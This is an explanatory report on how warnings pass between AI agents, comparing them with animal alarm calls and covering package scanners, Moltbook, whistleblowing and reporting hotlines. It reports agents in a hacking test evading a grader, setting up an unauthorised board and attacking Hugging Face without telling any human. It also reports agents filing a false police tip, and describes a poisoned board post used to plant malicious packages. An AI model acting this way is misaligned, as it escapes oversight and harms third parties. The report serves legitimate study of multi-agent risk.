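# How risk warnings spread and degrade among interacting AI agents

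## What is a warning between AI agents, and how can it fail?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. The model is a program that learned from vast quantities of text to predict what comes next. It decides what to do, and the software around it lets it run commands, read files, search the web and keep notes. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) contrast agents with automated workflows, which follow a fixed sequence of steps. An agent chooses each step based on what it has just observed, so it can handle more situations but is harder to predict.

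A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents that exchange messages or share files, memory or resources. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of these systems, counts participants whose outputs can affect one another, regardless of how many models they run on. By that standard, twenty interacting agents running on one model form a multi-agent system, but a single agent that privately consults three models does not.

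Agents in such a system sometimes discover a danger to other agents before those agents do. A warning is a message that tells its receiver about a possible danger, such as a software package that steals passwords or an agent that reports results it never obtained. The agent that first gives the warning is the sender, an agent that passes it on is a relay, and an agent that must decide whether to act on it is a receiver. The same agent can be a receiver and then a relay.

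### How a warning travels

An agent can send a warning directly to another agent, report it to a coordinating agent, or post it to a board or memory that many agents read. At least one product supports all three routes. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature of the company's coding agent in which one session, the lead, starts several others, its teammates. Each agent has a mailbox, stored as a file on disk, and any teammate can message any other by name. When a teammate finishes and stops, the software sends the lead a notification with the teammate's final answer. The agents also share a task list showing which tasks are pending, in progress or completed.

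Who receives a warning depends on how it is sent. In Claude Code, an agent has to message each recipient separately, so a direct warning protects only the agents the sender thought of. A report to a coordinator can reach the whole team if the coordinator passes it on. Reid and colleagues point out that agents under a coordinator generally cannot see the full task, so the coordinator's weaknesses limit the whole team. If the coordinator leaves a warning out of its summary, the other agents cannot tell that it is missing.

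*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) traces shared boards to the "blackboard" programs of around 1980, in which several problem-solvers worked in a common workspace. The paper's system for coding agents has no controller. Agents take work from a queue, see what their peers are doing, and append findings or corrections to a shared record. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) goes further in one respect, since its agents communicate only through the board.

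A post on a board also lasts. Yang and colleagues treat passing messages and writing shared state as separate security problems because stored information can influence an agent long after the exchange that produced it. An agent that starts work tomorrow will still find today's warning, which is useful if the warning was right. If it was wrong, someone has to post an all-clear, a message that withdraws an earlier warning, for the new agent to find.

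### Signals and cues

Agents can learn of danger without being warned, just as a pigeon can learn of a hawk by seeing its neighbour take off. Biologists distinguish such cues from signals. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* defines a signal as an act or structure that affects the behaviour of others, that evolved because of that effect, and that works because the response to it also evolved. A cue is information that an animal gives off without any such evolutionary history. Turner, Spike and Magrath (2023), in *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, give the example of a frog hearing the wingbeats of a hunting bat.

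An alarm signal can be hard to tell from incidental noise. Crested pigeons have modified wing feathers that whistle, and the whistle makes a foraging flock take off. *The relative contribution of acoustic signals versus movement cues in group coordination* (Liao, Magrath and colleagues, 2024) classes the whistle as an alarm signal, although a casual listener would hear only a bird leaving.

For AI agents, a signal is something designed or trained to inform, rather than something that evolved to do so. A post about a bad package is a signal. An agent that suddenly halts, or removes a package from its project without comment, gives only a cue. It may have halted because of danger, but it may also have finished, crashed or run out of budget. According to Anthropic's documentation, teammate agents sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks the tasks that depend on it. Another agent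 could mistake the stalled task for a sign of danger. A cue also comes without a reason or a claim that others could check, whereas the receiver of a signal can ask the sender what it found.

### Four outcomes, and a worked example

Suppose twenty coding agents install the ready-made software they need from a shared package registry. One of them runs a security check on a package and then posts on a shared board that the package is compromised. In the registry, 1% of packages are malicious. This is the base rate, or how common the danger is before any warning. The check flags 90% of malicious packages and 5% of safe ones. An agent that halts loses 1 unit of work and avoids the harm, while an agent that installs a malicious package loses 50 units.

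Each time the sender checks a package, one of four things happens. If the package is malicious, a warning is a hit and silence is a miss. If the package is safe, a warning is a false alarm and silence is correct. For 10,000 packages, with a sender that posts a warning whenever the check flags something, the expected counts are these:

| | Malicious package (100) | Safe package (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
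| Sender warns | Hit: 90 | False alarm: 495 |
| Sender stays silent | Miss: 10 | Correct silence: 9,405 |

These round numbers are not far from what real scanners achieve. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 safe packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript. One popular scanner, GuardDog, caught 89.9% of the malicious packages, and its 97% precision implies that it flagged about 2.5% of the safe ones. Packj, in the mode that only reads the code, caught 98.7% of the malware but raised 6,234 false alarms on the 7,288 safe packages. GENIE almost never flagged a safe package but missed more than half of the malicious ones.

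The base rate of 1% is fairly high. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) scanned 91,949 packages from PyPI, the Python package registry, over 37 days and found about 2.5 malicious ones a day, or roughly 0.1% of the packages scanned. That counts only the malware their detector caught, so the true share was somewhat higher.

Packj and GENIE illustrate a choice that every sender faces. Turner and colleagues, who model mathematically how animals listen to the alarm calls of other species, describe it as setting a threshold. With a "gullible" threshold, a sender misses few dangers but raises many false alarms, and with a "fastidious" one it does the reverse. Which is better depends on how much harm each error does. In the package example, an agent can lose 50 from a miss but loses only 1 from a false alarm, so a sender that makes more mistakes in total may still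 be more useful if the extra mistakes are false alarms. Similarly, in the model, callers that face much the same dangers as their listeners make more errors overall, yet their calls are the most worth heeding.

The same warning can also be a hit for one receiver and a false alarm for another. Hornbills respond to monkeys' alarm calls about crowned eagles, which also hunt hornbills, but ignore their calls about leopards, which don't threaten them. Similarly, a warning about malicious code that runs only on Windows is a false alarm for an agent working on Linux.

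### Three ways for warnings to fail

Over-caution means avoiding or halting more than the danger justifies. For example, the sender flags a safe package, all twenty agents halt at a total cost of 20, and several then refuse everything else from the same publisher. An agent that never installs the package never discovers that it was harmless, so the avoidance can continue long after the mistaken warning.

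A warning is ignored when receivers hear it but do not act on it, which does harm if the warning is true. After a dozen false alarms, the nineteen receivers dismiss the sender's posts and install a package that is in fact malicious. Together they lose 950, when they would have lost 19 by halting.

A malicious false alarm is one that somebody raises to do damage. For example, an attacker who can write to the board can make twenty agents stop work with a single post claiming that a safe, widely used package is compromised. If the post also recommends a "clean" replacement that the attacker wrote, each agent that installs it loses 50.

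Software teams already know the first two failures from their own tools. On 23 July 2025, a security advisory marked Stylus, a legitimate npm package, as malicious, and builds that depended on it broke. Checkmarx's *When Vigilance Causes an Outage* compares the episode to the disruption in 2016, when a maintainer removed a small package called left-pad from the registry. As for ignored warnings, Montaruli and colleagues report that PyPI began a trial of automatic malware scanning in 2020 and abandoned it two years later because it produced too many false positives. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes analysts who have to review more than 4,000 false alerts a week, and organisations that respond to the fatigue by turning off their security tools or loosening the settings. These cases involve people reacting to scanners, and few experiments have directly tested whether AI agents react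 to one another in the same way.

### Why compare agents with animals?

Much of the theory about warnings comes from the study of alarm calls, which have a good deal in common with warnings between AI agents. In both, one sender has many receivers. Liao and colleagues note that an alarm call can reach a whole group almost at once, including members that are out of sight or not paying attention, and that starlings call more often in long grass, where they cannot easily see each other. A post on a shared board similarly reaches agents that are each busy with their own files.

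The danger is uncertain in both cases because harmless things can look like harmful ones. Birds give alarms at harmless animals that resemble predators. Guo and colleagues trace most of package scanners' detection errors to malicious and safe packages calling the same operating system functions. For example, the command that starts an ordinary build script can also give an intruder control of the machine.

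There is also little time to investigate a warning. In July 2026 an attacker compromised packages of AsyncAPI, an open-source project, through an automated process in the project's code repository. According to Microsoft (2026), the malicious change was timestamped 05:08, and the first observed download of one of the stable releases by an outside user came at 08:49. A receiver that wanted to investigate before deciding would have had less than four hours, even counting from the attacker's first move rather than the first warning.

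Finally, the caller and receiver can have different interests. Animals differ in how vulnerable they are to a given predator, and a less vulnerable species tends to pay less attention to the calls of a more vulnerable one, because heeding them would make it flee unnecessarily. Reid and colleagues expect similar friction inside a single company, where separate departments run agents with separate objectives. For example, a late release matters little to an agent responsible for security but a lot to one responsible for the release. The central question of signalling theory is what keeps a warning honest when interests diverge.

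### Where the comparison breaks down

Alarm calls evolved, so over enough generations animals would stop responding to a call that did not benefit them. An AI agent's response to a warning comes instead from its training data, feedback on quite different tasks, and its operator's instructions. Selection can still act on agents, however. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a summary of a 2025 study of multi-agent risks, lists selection pressures among the risk factors, since competition and repeated deployment can favour some behaviours over others. An operator who keeps replacing agents that halt too often is selecting for agents that ignore alarms, even if unintentionally.

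Many agents are also copies of one model. In Claude Code, a teammate runs on the lead's model unless someone chooses another. Two starlings in a flock have different eyes and different positions in the grass, but twenty copies of a model that read the same file are liable to misread it in the same way. Such correlated errors, which several agents make together because they share a model, data or context, make agreement weaker evidence than it looks. If all twenty agents in the example ran the same check on the same package, their twenty identical verdicts would provide no more information than one.

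Text lets agents give more specific warnings than animal alarm calls do. Vervet monkeys, whose calls are among the most specific of the classic examples, have different ones for leopards, eagles and snakes, and listeners respond to each with a suitable escape. An agent can name the package, the version, the suspicious line of code and the test that would settle the matter. But a relay can paraphrase text, and Yang and colleagues warn that summarising may strip out the origin that a later decision needs. Text can also carry instructions, as with the attacker's "clean" replacement. As a precaution, Claude Code labels messages from another session so that the receiving agent knows they did not come from the user. In one mode, an automatic filter also reviews messages before delivery and can block them, presumably including true warnings.

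The last difference is memory. A bird that has lived through a week of false alarms remembers them. A new Claude Code teammate starts with the project's standing instructions and a prompt from the lead, but none of the lead's conversation history, so it cannot know that a sender's last dozen warnings were false unless someone writes that down. Shared memory creates the opposite problem. The 2025 blackboard system replaced the agents' private memories with a board that stores every message. In such a system, one agent's false alarm enters every other agent's memory as soon as it is posted.

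## Do AI agents warn one another today?

Most of the public evidence comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents post in topic communities, comment and vote, while people are supposed only to watch. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the site had more than 1.5 million registered agents within a week. One of them reportedly found a bug in Moltbook's code and posted about it, and other agents wrote and installed a patch. If that is what happened, one agent's warning led others to act. But a site that large will produce a few such cases even if they are unusual, so several research groups have tried to count how often such behavior occurs.

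### Cautioning replies on Moltbook

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents to find out how often agents give each other instructions and whether other agents object. They counted a post as "action-inducing" if it contained at least one term from a list that included "run", "execute", "must", "should" and "how to". By this measure, 7,173 posts (18.4%) contained instructions.

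The researchers also used word lists to sort the replies. A comment with phrases such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this" counted as "norm enforcement", the category closest to a warning. The other categories were endorsement, toxicity and everything else, which held most of the comments. Across all posts, endorsement was more common than norm enforcement. Norm enforcement made up a larger share of the replies to action-inducing posts than of the replies to other posts. The researchers call this difference significant but give no percentages in the text, so it is unclear how often a risky instruction drew a caution.

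These measures are crude. A single "should" puts a post in the action-inducing group, so a recommendation to read a poem can count as a risky instruction. A comment that calls a post "not risky" may count as a caution. The sample also had only 5,712 comments for 39,026 posts, so at least 85% of the posts had no comments at all.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents through the site's first month and found a clearer case of agents objecting to something. On 9 February, automated posts for a token-trading scheme called mbc-20 made up 96% of all posts. Feng and colleagues collected 886 posts that discussed the scheme in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency and classed 305 as complaints, including some from communities the spam had never reached. The complaints were few compared with the nearly 600,000 posts the scheme produced that month. They also concerned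 a nuisance that was already easy to see, whereas a warning is most useful when the receiver has not yet noticed the danger.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies and the least encouraging. It covered 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments collected over 40 days. It found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads, so most agents that posted a dangerous instruction would never have seen a reply telling them to stop. In 85.6% of conversations, no reply received a reply of its own, so nobody confirmed or disputed any warning given in a reply. Leaked passwords for online services and discussions of how to attack servers stayed on the site unchallenged.

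Zerhoudi and colleagues also trained a program to classify how each comment related to the post above it. The program classified 64.6% of comments as having no argumentative connection to the post and only 0.01% as conflicting with it. That is hard to reconcile with a community that regularly challenges risky advice. The two studies may be measuring different things, since an agent can add "this is risky" to a friendly comment without contradicting the post. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026), a review of the research on Moltbook, reports that agents sometimes push back on risky instructions, but inconsistently.

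### Why so few warnings?

The agents' instructions may explain much of this. Moltbook's agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. Every 30 minutes, the agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it, checking the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instructions to study how agents responded when the instructions changed. Agents ignored general encouragement, such as advice to upvote good posts, until Moltbook made the advice an explicit step in the checklist. They also kept no memory between sessions, so an agent that read a warning in the morning would not have remembered it in the afternoon.

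The scarcity of warnings on Moltbook is therefore weak evidence about how the underlying models would behave elsewhere. Agents given a checklist that included looking for dangerous posts and replying to them might produce many warnings, though not necessarily good ones.

Even a complete record of Moltbook would not show whether warnings changed what agents did, or who wrote them. Manik and Wang had no information on whether any agent carried out the instructions it read, so they could not tell whether a warning had stopped an agent from doing so. They treat everything in their data as written by agents, but Priyanshu and colleagues built their simulation from an early snapshot, taken "before significant human infiltration". A cautioning reply could come from the model's own judgement, from an owner who told the agent what to write, or from a person posing as an agent.

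### Warnings during the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents on hacking tasks, the agents set up an unauthorised message board and used it to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises to find out what the agents had done. The investigators had transcripts of the agents' reasoning as well as their messages, so they could sometimes trace a warning to its effect.

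MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes two cases in which the agents warned one another. In the first, an agent tried to reset its own working environment and was never heard from again. A warning then appeared on the board that the damage was permanent and that nobody should repeat the test. In the second, an agent proposed e-mailing the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the plan after a peer objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). Moltbook lacks this kind of evidence that an agent changed its conduct after a warning.

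One of the board's most influential warnings was false. After reading a paper about the test, the agents concluded that the grader would examine their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained in the wrong way. They began to treat any agent that had seen such an answer as "poisoned". OpenAI ran no such check, and those answers would have earned full marks. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to learn about the grader or get around it, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

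Investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered warning a human, and none in which an agent did. One agent reasoned, "We can notify? No user." These counts are approximate because the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the material, and those agents repeatedly left out evidence and made errors. The overall pattern is still plausible. The agents warned each other about threats to their project but did not warn the people it threatened.

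Agents have set up meeting places elsewhere too. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that used a public wiki to trade answers during a timed test. Volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. The agents' known exchanges on the wiki consisted of help with their own tasks. Whether an agent gains anything by warning others depends on the incentives that its training and its operator give it.

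### E-mails to Bruce Schneier

An agent trying to alert a person has to decide whom to contact. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published by the security expert Bruce Schneier in September 2026, includes two emails whose senders described themselves as autonomous AI agents.

The first sender wrote that it had a server, $4.75 and 24 hours to turn the money into $10. It reported that over twenty hours, captchas, blocks on its internet address and minimum account ages had stopped it before any identity check could. It added that websites treat bots that declare themselves the same as bots that hide, which gives bots a reason to hide. The second sender had surveyed the sign-up forms of Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion sites. Of the 257 sites that required a written application, eight had put an instruction in the form to catch AI systems, and one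 of those instructions was in characters that people cannot see. The sender withheld that site's name because publishing it would have ruined the trap.

Neither e-mail concerns an emergency, and both contain careful observations. Oddly, both went to Schneier, who does not run the websites in question and could not change them. His explanation is that models' training text suggests he is someone to write to with "random computer and network security problems", since many people do. If this is right, the agents chose him because their training data connects him with security, without working out who could fix the problem.

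Copies of one model would also tend to pick the same person to contact. One commenter on Schneier's post wondered what will happen when a thousand agents reach the same conclusion about the same researchers. A well-known expert could then get more reports than anyone can read, without any reaching the company that needs to know.

It is uncertain whether agents sent the e-mails on their own initiative. When a reader suggested that a person might be pretending to be an autonomous AI, Schneier replied "Possibly" and added that both messages read like AI writing. The style is weak evidence that agents acted on their own, because a person can ask a model to write an e-mail.

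### Hotlines and reporting schemes

Since the summer of 2026, several groups have tried to create channels for receiving such reports. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, runs an AI Contact Hotline. According to MINT Research, an agent can send messages and files to the hotline and receives a private web address for the conversation. The reports go to Greenblatt. Senders do not have to prove who they are, so a person could pose as an agent, and one agent could pose as another.

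The hotline also has weaknesses that could expose an honest sender, such as an agent reporting its own operator. Greenblatt plans to keep the submissions indefinitely, and the company that carries the site's traffic records each sender's IP address. Encryption is optional and does not hide file names or times. No professional has audited the service's security.

A second hotline, agenthotline.ai, followed in September. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) describes both services as ways for agents to report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. Neither seems to have published how many reports it has received. Without authentication, it would also be hard to tell how many came from agents.

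FLARE-AI, which launched as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, has a broader purpose. It lets anyone report a flaw in an AI system by filling in one form, with as few as six required fields, and choosing which developers, security bodies and incident databases should receive it. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) explains that a flaw in one company's system often exists in others too, but whoever finds it otherwise has to report it to each company separately, which can take a day or more. For now, only a few organisations accept FLARE-AI reports directly. Its designers built it for human researchers and users, and recipients have to judge whether a report is true.

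The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is still a proposal, which more than 120 organisations, including the chip maker Nvidia, are drafting. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists companies, infrastructure operators and independent researchers among the intended participants. Agents appear only as the subject of reports. Members would have to report certain near misses and incidents such as an AI system breaking into others' computers, and they would have to preserve the agent's prompts and a log of its actions. That log would make a report easier to verify than an anonymous message. An Nvidia executive compared it to an aircraft's flight recorder. However, the draft gives companies no legal protection for disclosing embarrassing details, which may discourage them from reporting.

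None of these schemes is set up to warn other agents directly. SAFE would analyse incidents and recommend security measures, and FLARE-AI produces machine-readable reports. An agent might eventually benefit from either, but an organisation would first have to act on the report. SAFE's members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and the first confidential report to the exchange would be due within four business days. The AsyncAPI malware reached its first known outside user in less than four hours. These schemes could help people fix a recurring weakness, but they are too slow to stop an agent about to install a bad package.

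### Should AI systems report misconduct?

The case for letting AI systems report wrongdoing is strongest where they see things that people don't. The essay *AIs as Whistleblowers* makes this case for AI companies, where agents increasingly do the research. In its main example, an agent asked to speed up a training process notices that an outside account can download unreleased models, and discovers that its user set up the access and switched off the alerts. Telling the user would warn the culprit, but if the agent says nothing, perhaps nobody will find out, because the company's employees may no longer follow the work closely enough to notice. Employees who do notice may stay quiet because reporting would put their careers at risk.

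Unlike an agent posting on a shared board, an agent making this sort of report has to hide its suspicion from anyone who might tip off the culprit, which may include other agents. The essay therefore proposes a confidential channel to designated reviewers, and private workspaces where an agent can collect evidence.

The most obvious objection to whistleblowing by AI agents is that they can be wrong. O'Reilly's *Whistle Blowing Models* described attempts by Anthropic's models to contact the police as something seen only in tests, but it has since happened outside tests. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, reports that on 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its agents had filed a false murder tip with the police in Philadelphia. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, quoted in *AIs as Whistleblowers*, calls whistleblowing by the model "unintended behavior"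 and advises against giving the model powerful tools in settings where it may come across apparent evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing.

*AIs as Whistleblowers* replies that nobody has yet trained models to report well, and it recommends that they investigate first. In one of its examples, an agent sees that somebody has removed three safety tests. A hasty agent would report sabotage at once, but a better one checks the records, finds that two senior engineers approved the change and that improved tests replaced the old ones, and files no report. The essay also suggests that reviewers give AI reports little weight until testing has shown how reliable those reports are. This limits the harm from false reports, but reviewers may also set aside a true one.

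Manipulation is a harder problem. Someone who wants to ruin a colleague could plant evidence for an agent to find, and careful investigation helps less if the evidence was designed to withstand it. The company itself could also interfere with the reporting channel. An external channel would avoid that interference, but it could reveal trade secrets or, if the report is wrong, expose an innocent company to regulatory action. The essay leaves open when an agent should report outside the company.

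On privacy, the essay argues that an agent reads only what it already has permission to read, and that AI companies are planning far more extensive monitoring anyway. This argument is incomplete, because permission to read a document for one task does not obviously include permission to send it to someone else. It is also weaker outside AI companies. The researcher Jan Kulveit has proposed a direct line from AI assistants to their developers, and a commenter objected that clients would stop sharing the information the work requires, as they would with a consultant who put a tape recorder on the table.

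Finally, ordinary monitoring might make reports from agents unnecessary, and the Hugging Face attack offers some support for this. By MINT Research's account, more than 90% of the agents on the board at the time joined the attack, and none told a human. OpenAI has since concluded that its automatic monitors, which read agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it had not been running them on those tests.

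## What keeps a warning honest?

A warning takes time to give, and the sender may get nothing back if the danger threatens only other agents. Animals face a harsher version of this problem, because an alarm call can show a predator where the caller is. Many species give alarm calls anyway, and their companions keep responding. This is puzzling because an animal would seem to do better if it kept quiet and listened to others' calls, or if it gave false alarms and ate the food its companions left behind. Biologists have several explanations, and only some of them apply to AI agents.

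### What a call costs

Sherman (1977), in *Nepotism and the Evolution of Alarm Calls*, measured the danger of calling among Belding's ground squirrels in a mountain meadow in California. Over three summers, Sherman and his assistants saw weasels, coyotes and other predatory mammals meet the squirrels 102 times. The predators stalked or chased 13% of the squirrels that called (14 of 107), but only 5% of those that stayed silent (8 of 168).

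Such evidence is rare because people seldom see predators hunt. In *The Evolution of Alarm Communication in Rodents*, Blumstein (2007) found no other research on squirrels and their relatives that compared the fates of callers and silent animals. Another researcher saw 13 kills in 18 years of fieldwork, and none of the victims was calling.

The risk of calling also depends on the predator. When a hawk attacks, Belding's ground squirrels that give an alarm call escape more often than silent ones, probably because the silent ones haven't noticed the hawk. Some other rodents call only once they have reached a burrow entrance. Calling that is this safe needs no special explanation.

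### Who gains from a call?

In 1965 the biologist John Maynard Smith proposed that risky alarm calls evolve because they save the caller's relatives. Relatives share many of the caller's genes, so a gene that makes an animal call can spread even if it sometimes gets the caller killed. Biologists call this kin selection.

Sherman's squirrels fit the idea well. Females settle near their birthplace, among their mothers, sisters and daughters, while males move away. At least one squirrel called in 40 of 47 encounters with a predator when only females were present, compared with 4 of 22 when only males were. Among females with young of their own that year, those with a living daughter or granddaughter but no other known relatives called on 18 of 27 occasions, compared with 5 of 24 for those with no known relatives. Females whose only living relatives were a mother or sister also called more than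 females with none, so the calls were not just parental care.

Other species fit less well. Zuberbühler's review, *Alarm Calls*, finds the strongest evidence in parents that warn their offspring. For siblings and more distant relatives, the pattern varies between species, and often between males and females.

A caller may also benefit directly. Eric Charnov and John Krebs suggested in 1975 that a caller can manipulate its companions into fleeing all at once, and that the confusion makes it harder for the predator to catch any particular animal, including the caller. Sherman looked for such confusion among the ground squirrels and saw none.

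Some calls seem to deter the predator itself. Leopards in the Taï Forest of Ivory Coast hide near monkeys and wait for one to come down to the ground. Zuberbühler describes how researchers radio-collared leopards and found that they typically left once the monkeys had spotted them and started calling. Diana monkeys called loudly when researchers played recordings of leopards or eagles, but never for recordings of chimpanzees or human poachers, which can pursue monkeys in the trees. Calling would not drive a chimpanzee away and would only help it find the monkeys.

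### Do callers consider what others know?

An animal can also benefit when unrelated companions survive, for example because it needs them in a fight. If so, it should call mainly when they don't yet know about the danger. Field experiments with model snakes have tested this in apes and monkeys.

Girard-Buttoz, Surbeck and colleagues (2020), in *Information transfer efficiency differs in wild chimpanzees and bonobos*, put model Gaboon vipers in the path of five wild communities. They hid each model behind a log or large root and filmed every animal that approached. 52 chimpanzees and 30 bonobos saw a model. The first animal to arrive was about equally likely to startle in both species (75% for chimpanzees and 71% for bonobos). Among later arrivals, only 13% of chimpanzees startled, compared with 43% of bonobos. Of these later arrivals, 94% of the chimpanzees had heard an alarm call before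 they saw the model, compared with 62% of the bonobos.

Chimpanzees were more likely to call if nobody else had, whereas bonobos were more likely to call if somebody already had. Girard-Buttoz and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees have more to lose from a companion's death. They defend territories against neighbours, sometimes in lethal fights, and larger groups tend to win. Bonobos do not defend territories, and their groups often meet peacefully. But a comparison of two species cannot establish the cause, and bonobo calls may also serve another purpose, such as acknowledging that the caller has seen the snake.

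Chimpanzees and bonobos both seemed to take account of their audience. When some animals nearby had not seen the snake, chimpanzees called 60% of the time and bonobos 65%, compared with 27% and 18% when all of them had seen it. The difference is large but narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.066).

Quintero, Touitou and colleagues (2022), in *An Audience Effect in Sooty Mangabey Alarm Calling*, ran a similar experiment with a group of about 80 monkeys in Taï. In 22 trials with seven model vipers, 27 monkeys came upon a snake without having been warned, and 21 of them called. They called less when more monkeys were close by, and more when one of those monkeys was a "friend", a partner the caller often groomed with or had other friendly contact with. Across all 150 encounters, including those of monkeys that arrived later, monkeys that had already heard an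 alarm gave fewer calls.

Researchers disagree about whether such callers intend to inform anyone. Quintero and colleagues lean towards thinking that the mangabeys do, since their calls depended on who was there as well as on the snake. They concede that emotion could produce the same pattern, because a monkey with few companions nearby may be more frightened, and a friend's presence may also affect how agitated it is. Other details count against an intention to inform. The mangabeys never started calling again when a new monkey arrived, and how much they called didn't depend on how quickly others arrived. An earlier experiment with mangabeys, mostly juveniles, found no adjustment to friends or to animals that didn't know about the snake. Girard-Buttoz and colleagues take no position on whether apes understand what others know.

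Calls can be honest without such understanding. A signal is honest if it is reliable enough, on average, for receivers to gain by responding. A monkey that calls because it is afraid gives an honest warning if the things that frighten it are usually dangerous.

### Honesty between enemies

Common interest cannot fully explain why warnings stay honest, because prey also seem to give honest signals to predators. When an Arabian babbler, a group-living bird, spots a bird of prey, it barks loudly. The others often join it at the top of a tree and keep barking long after the whole flock knows about the threat. The biologists Amotz and Avishag Zahavi argued that the babblers are telling the predator they have seen it. Both sides gain if the predator then gives up a hunt that would probably fail.

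The Zahavis argued that barking from a treetop exposes a babbler to other predators. Because of this risk, barking is worthwhile only when the bird is fairly sure that it has seen something, and not all day in case an unseen predator is watching.

Bergstrom and Lachmann (2001), in *Alarm calls as costly signals of antipredator vigilance*, turned this argument into a mathematical model with one bird and one predator, which may or may not be present. Calling costs the bird *c*, the risk that a different predator will notice the call and catch it. If the bird stays silent and the predator attacks whenever it is there, the bird's risk of capture is

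*ψ = p × t*

where *p* is the probability that the predator is present, given what the bird has seen, and *t* is the probability that a chase would succeed. If predators leave callers alone, the bird should call when *c* is less than *ψ*.

For example, suppose *c* is 0.05. A bird that has glimpsed a shadow might put *p* at 0.1 and *t* at 0.3, so its risk is 0.03 and it should stay silent. A bird that sees a hawk clearly might put *p* at 0.9 and, because it is ready to flee, *t* at only 0.2. Its risk is 0.18, so it should call.

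The hawk must also have a reason to heed the call. Suppose the hawk gains 1 from catching the bird and loses 0.25 on any chase. Chasing a caller then brings it 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05 on average, while chasing a silent bird brings 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05. The hawk does best to chase only silent birds, so the call stays honest even though the two are enemies. If the bird lost nothing by calling, it would call at every shadow, and calls would no longer distinguish alert birds from unwary ones.

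The model predicts that birds will call more where predators are common, and that in some species a bird that sees a predator very early will leave silently because its risk is already low. The model leaves out the rest of the flock, so it cannot show how much of a real babbler's barking is meant for the predator rather than for other babblers.

However, *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) showed that signals can be honest without burdening the sender, even when interests conflict. This can happen when liars suffer a penalty if others find them out, while honest senders lose nothing.

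### When does a false alarm pay?

The simplest version of this idea needs only three quantities. Consider a sender that has no danger to report. If it stays silent, it gains and loses nothing. If it raises a false alarm, it gains *b*. With probability *q* the others find out, and the sender then loses *P*. On average, the false alarm brings it *b − qP*, so a sender that cares only about its own payoff stays honest if

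*qP > b*

Suppose several coding agents share one test machine. An agent can falsely warn that the machine is infected, wait for the others to stay away, and gain 4 hours of use (*b* = 4). A coordinator investigates one warning in five, and every investigation discovers the truth (*q* = 0.2). The sender expects to work with the same team on nine more jobs, and being trusted is worth 3 hours of machine time to it on each. If it is caught and the team never trusts it again, it loses 27 hours (*P* = 27). The expected penalty is 0.2 × 27 = 5.4 hours, which is more than the 4 hours it would gain, so the agent does better by being honest.

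That result depends on the coordinator's diligence, and on whether the sender has a future with the team under the same name:

| Situation | *P* | *qP* | Does a false alarm pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine more jobs, fixed name | 27 | 5.4 | No |
| The same, but the coordinator investigates only one warning in ten | 27 | 2.7 | Yes |
| Nine more jobs, but the sender can return under a new name that the team distrusts for one job | 3 | 0.6 | Yes |
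| The sender will never meet the team again | 0 | 0 | Yes |

If the sender can change its name, more checking won't deter false alarms. Even if the coordinator investigated every warning, the sender would risk only 3 hours to gain 4. The team could distrust every newcomer for longer, but if the coordinator investigated one warning in five, the distrust would have to last seven jobs before a false alarm stopped benefiting the sender. During that time, the team would also ignore true warnings from honest newcomers. Longer distrust wouldn't deter a sender that will never return.

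Penalties can also discourage honest senders from giving warnings. In the earlier package example, 495 of the sender's 585 warnings were false alarms, although it reported exactly what its security check found. If the coordinator punished honest mistakes as harshly as lies, that sender would lose an average of 0.85 × 0.2 × 27, or about 4.6 hours, per warning. Unless it gained something from protecting the others, it would do better to say nothing. To avoid this, the coordinator has to find out what the sender knew when it gave the warning, as well as whether the danger was real.

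The evidence for this kind of enforcement among animals is weak. Richardson's ground squirrels do respond less to callers whose earlier alarms came without a predator. But Blumstein doubts that animals trade warnings as favours, because a caller cannot keep a loud call from reaching those that never call in return. No rodent is known to take turns at calling, or to stop calling when its neighbours are unreliable. Sherman likewise found that female ground squirrels with living relatives called just as readily around unrelated squirrels that seldom or never called.

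### What could keep AI agents honest?

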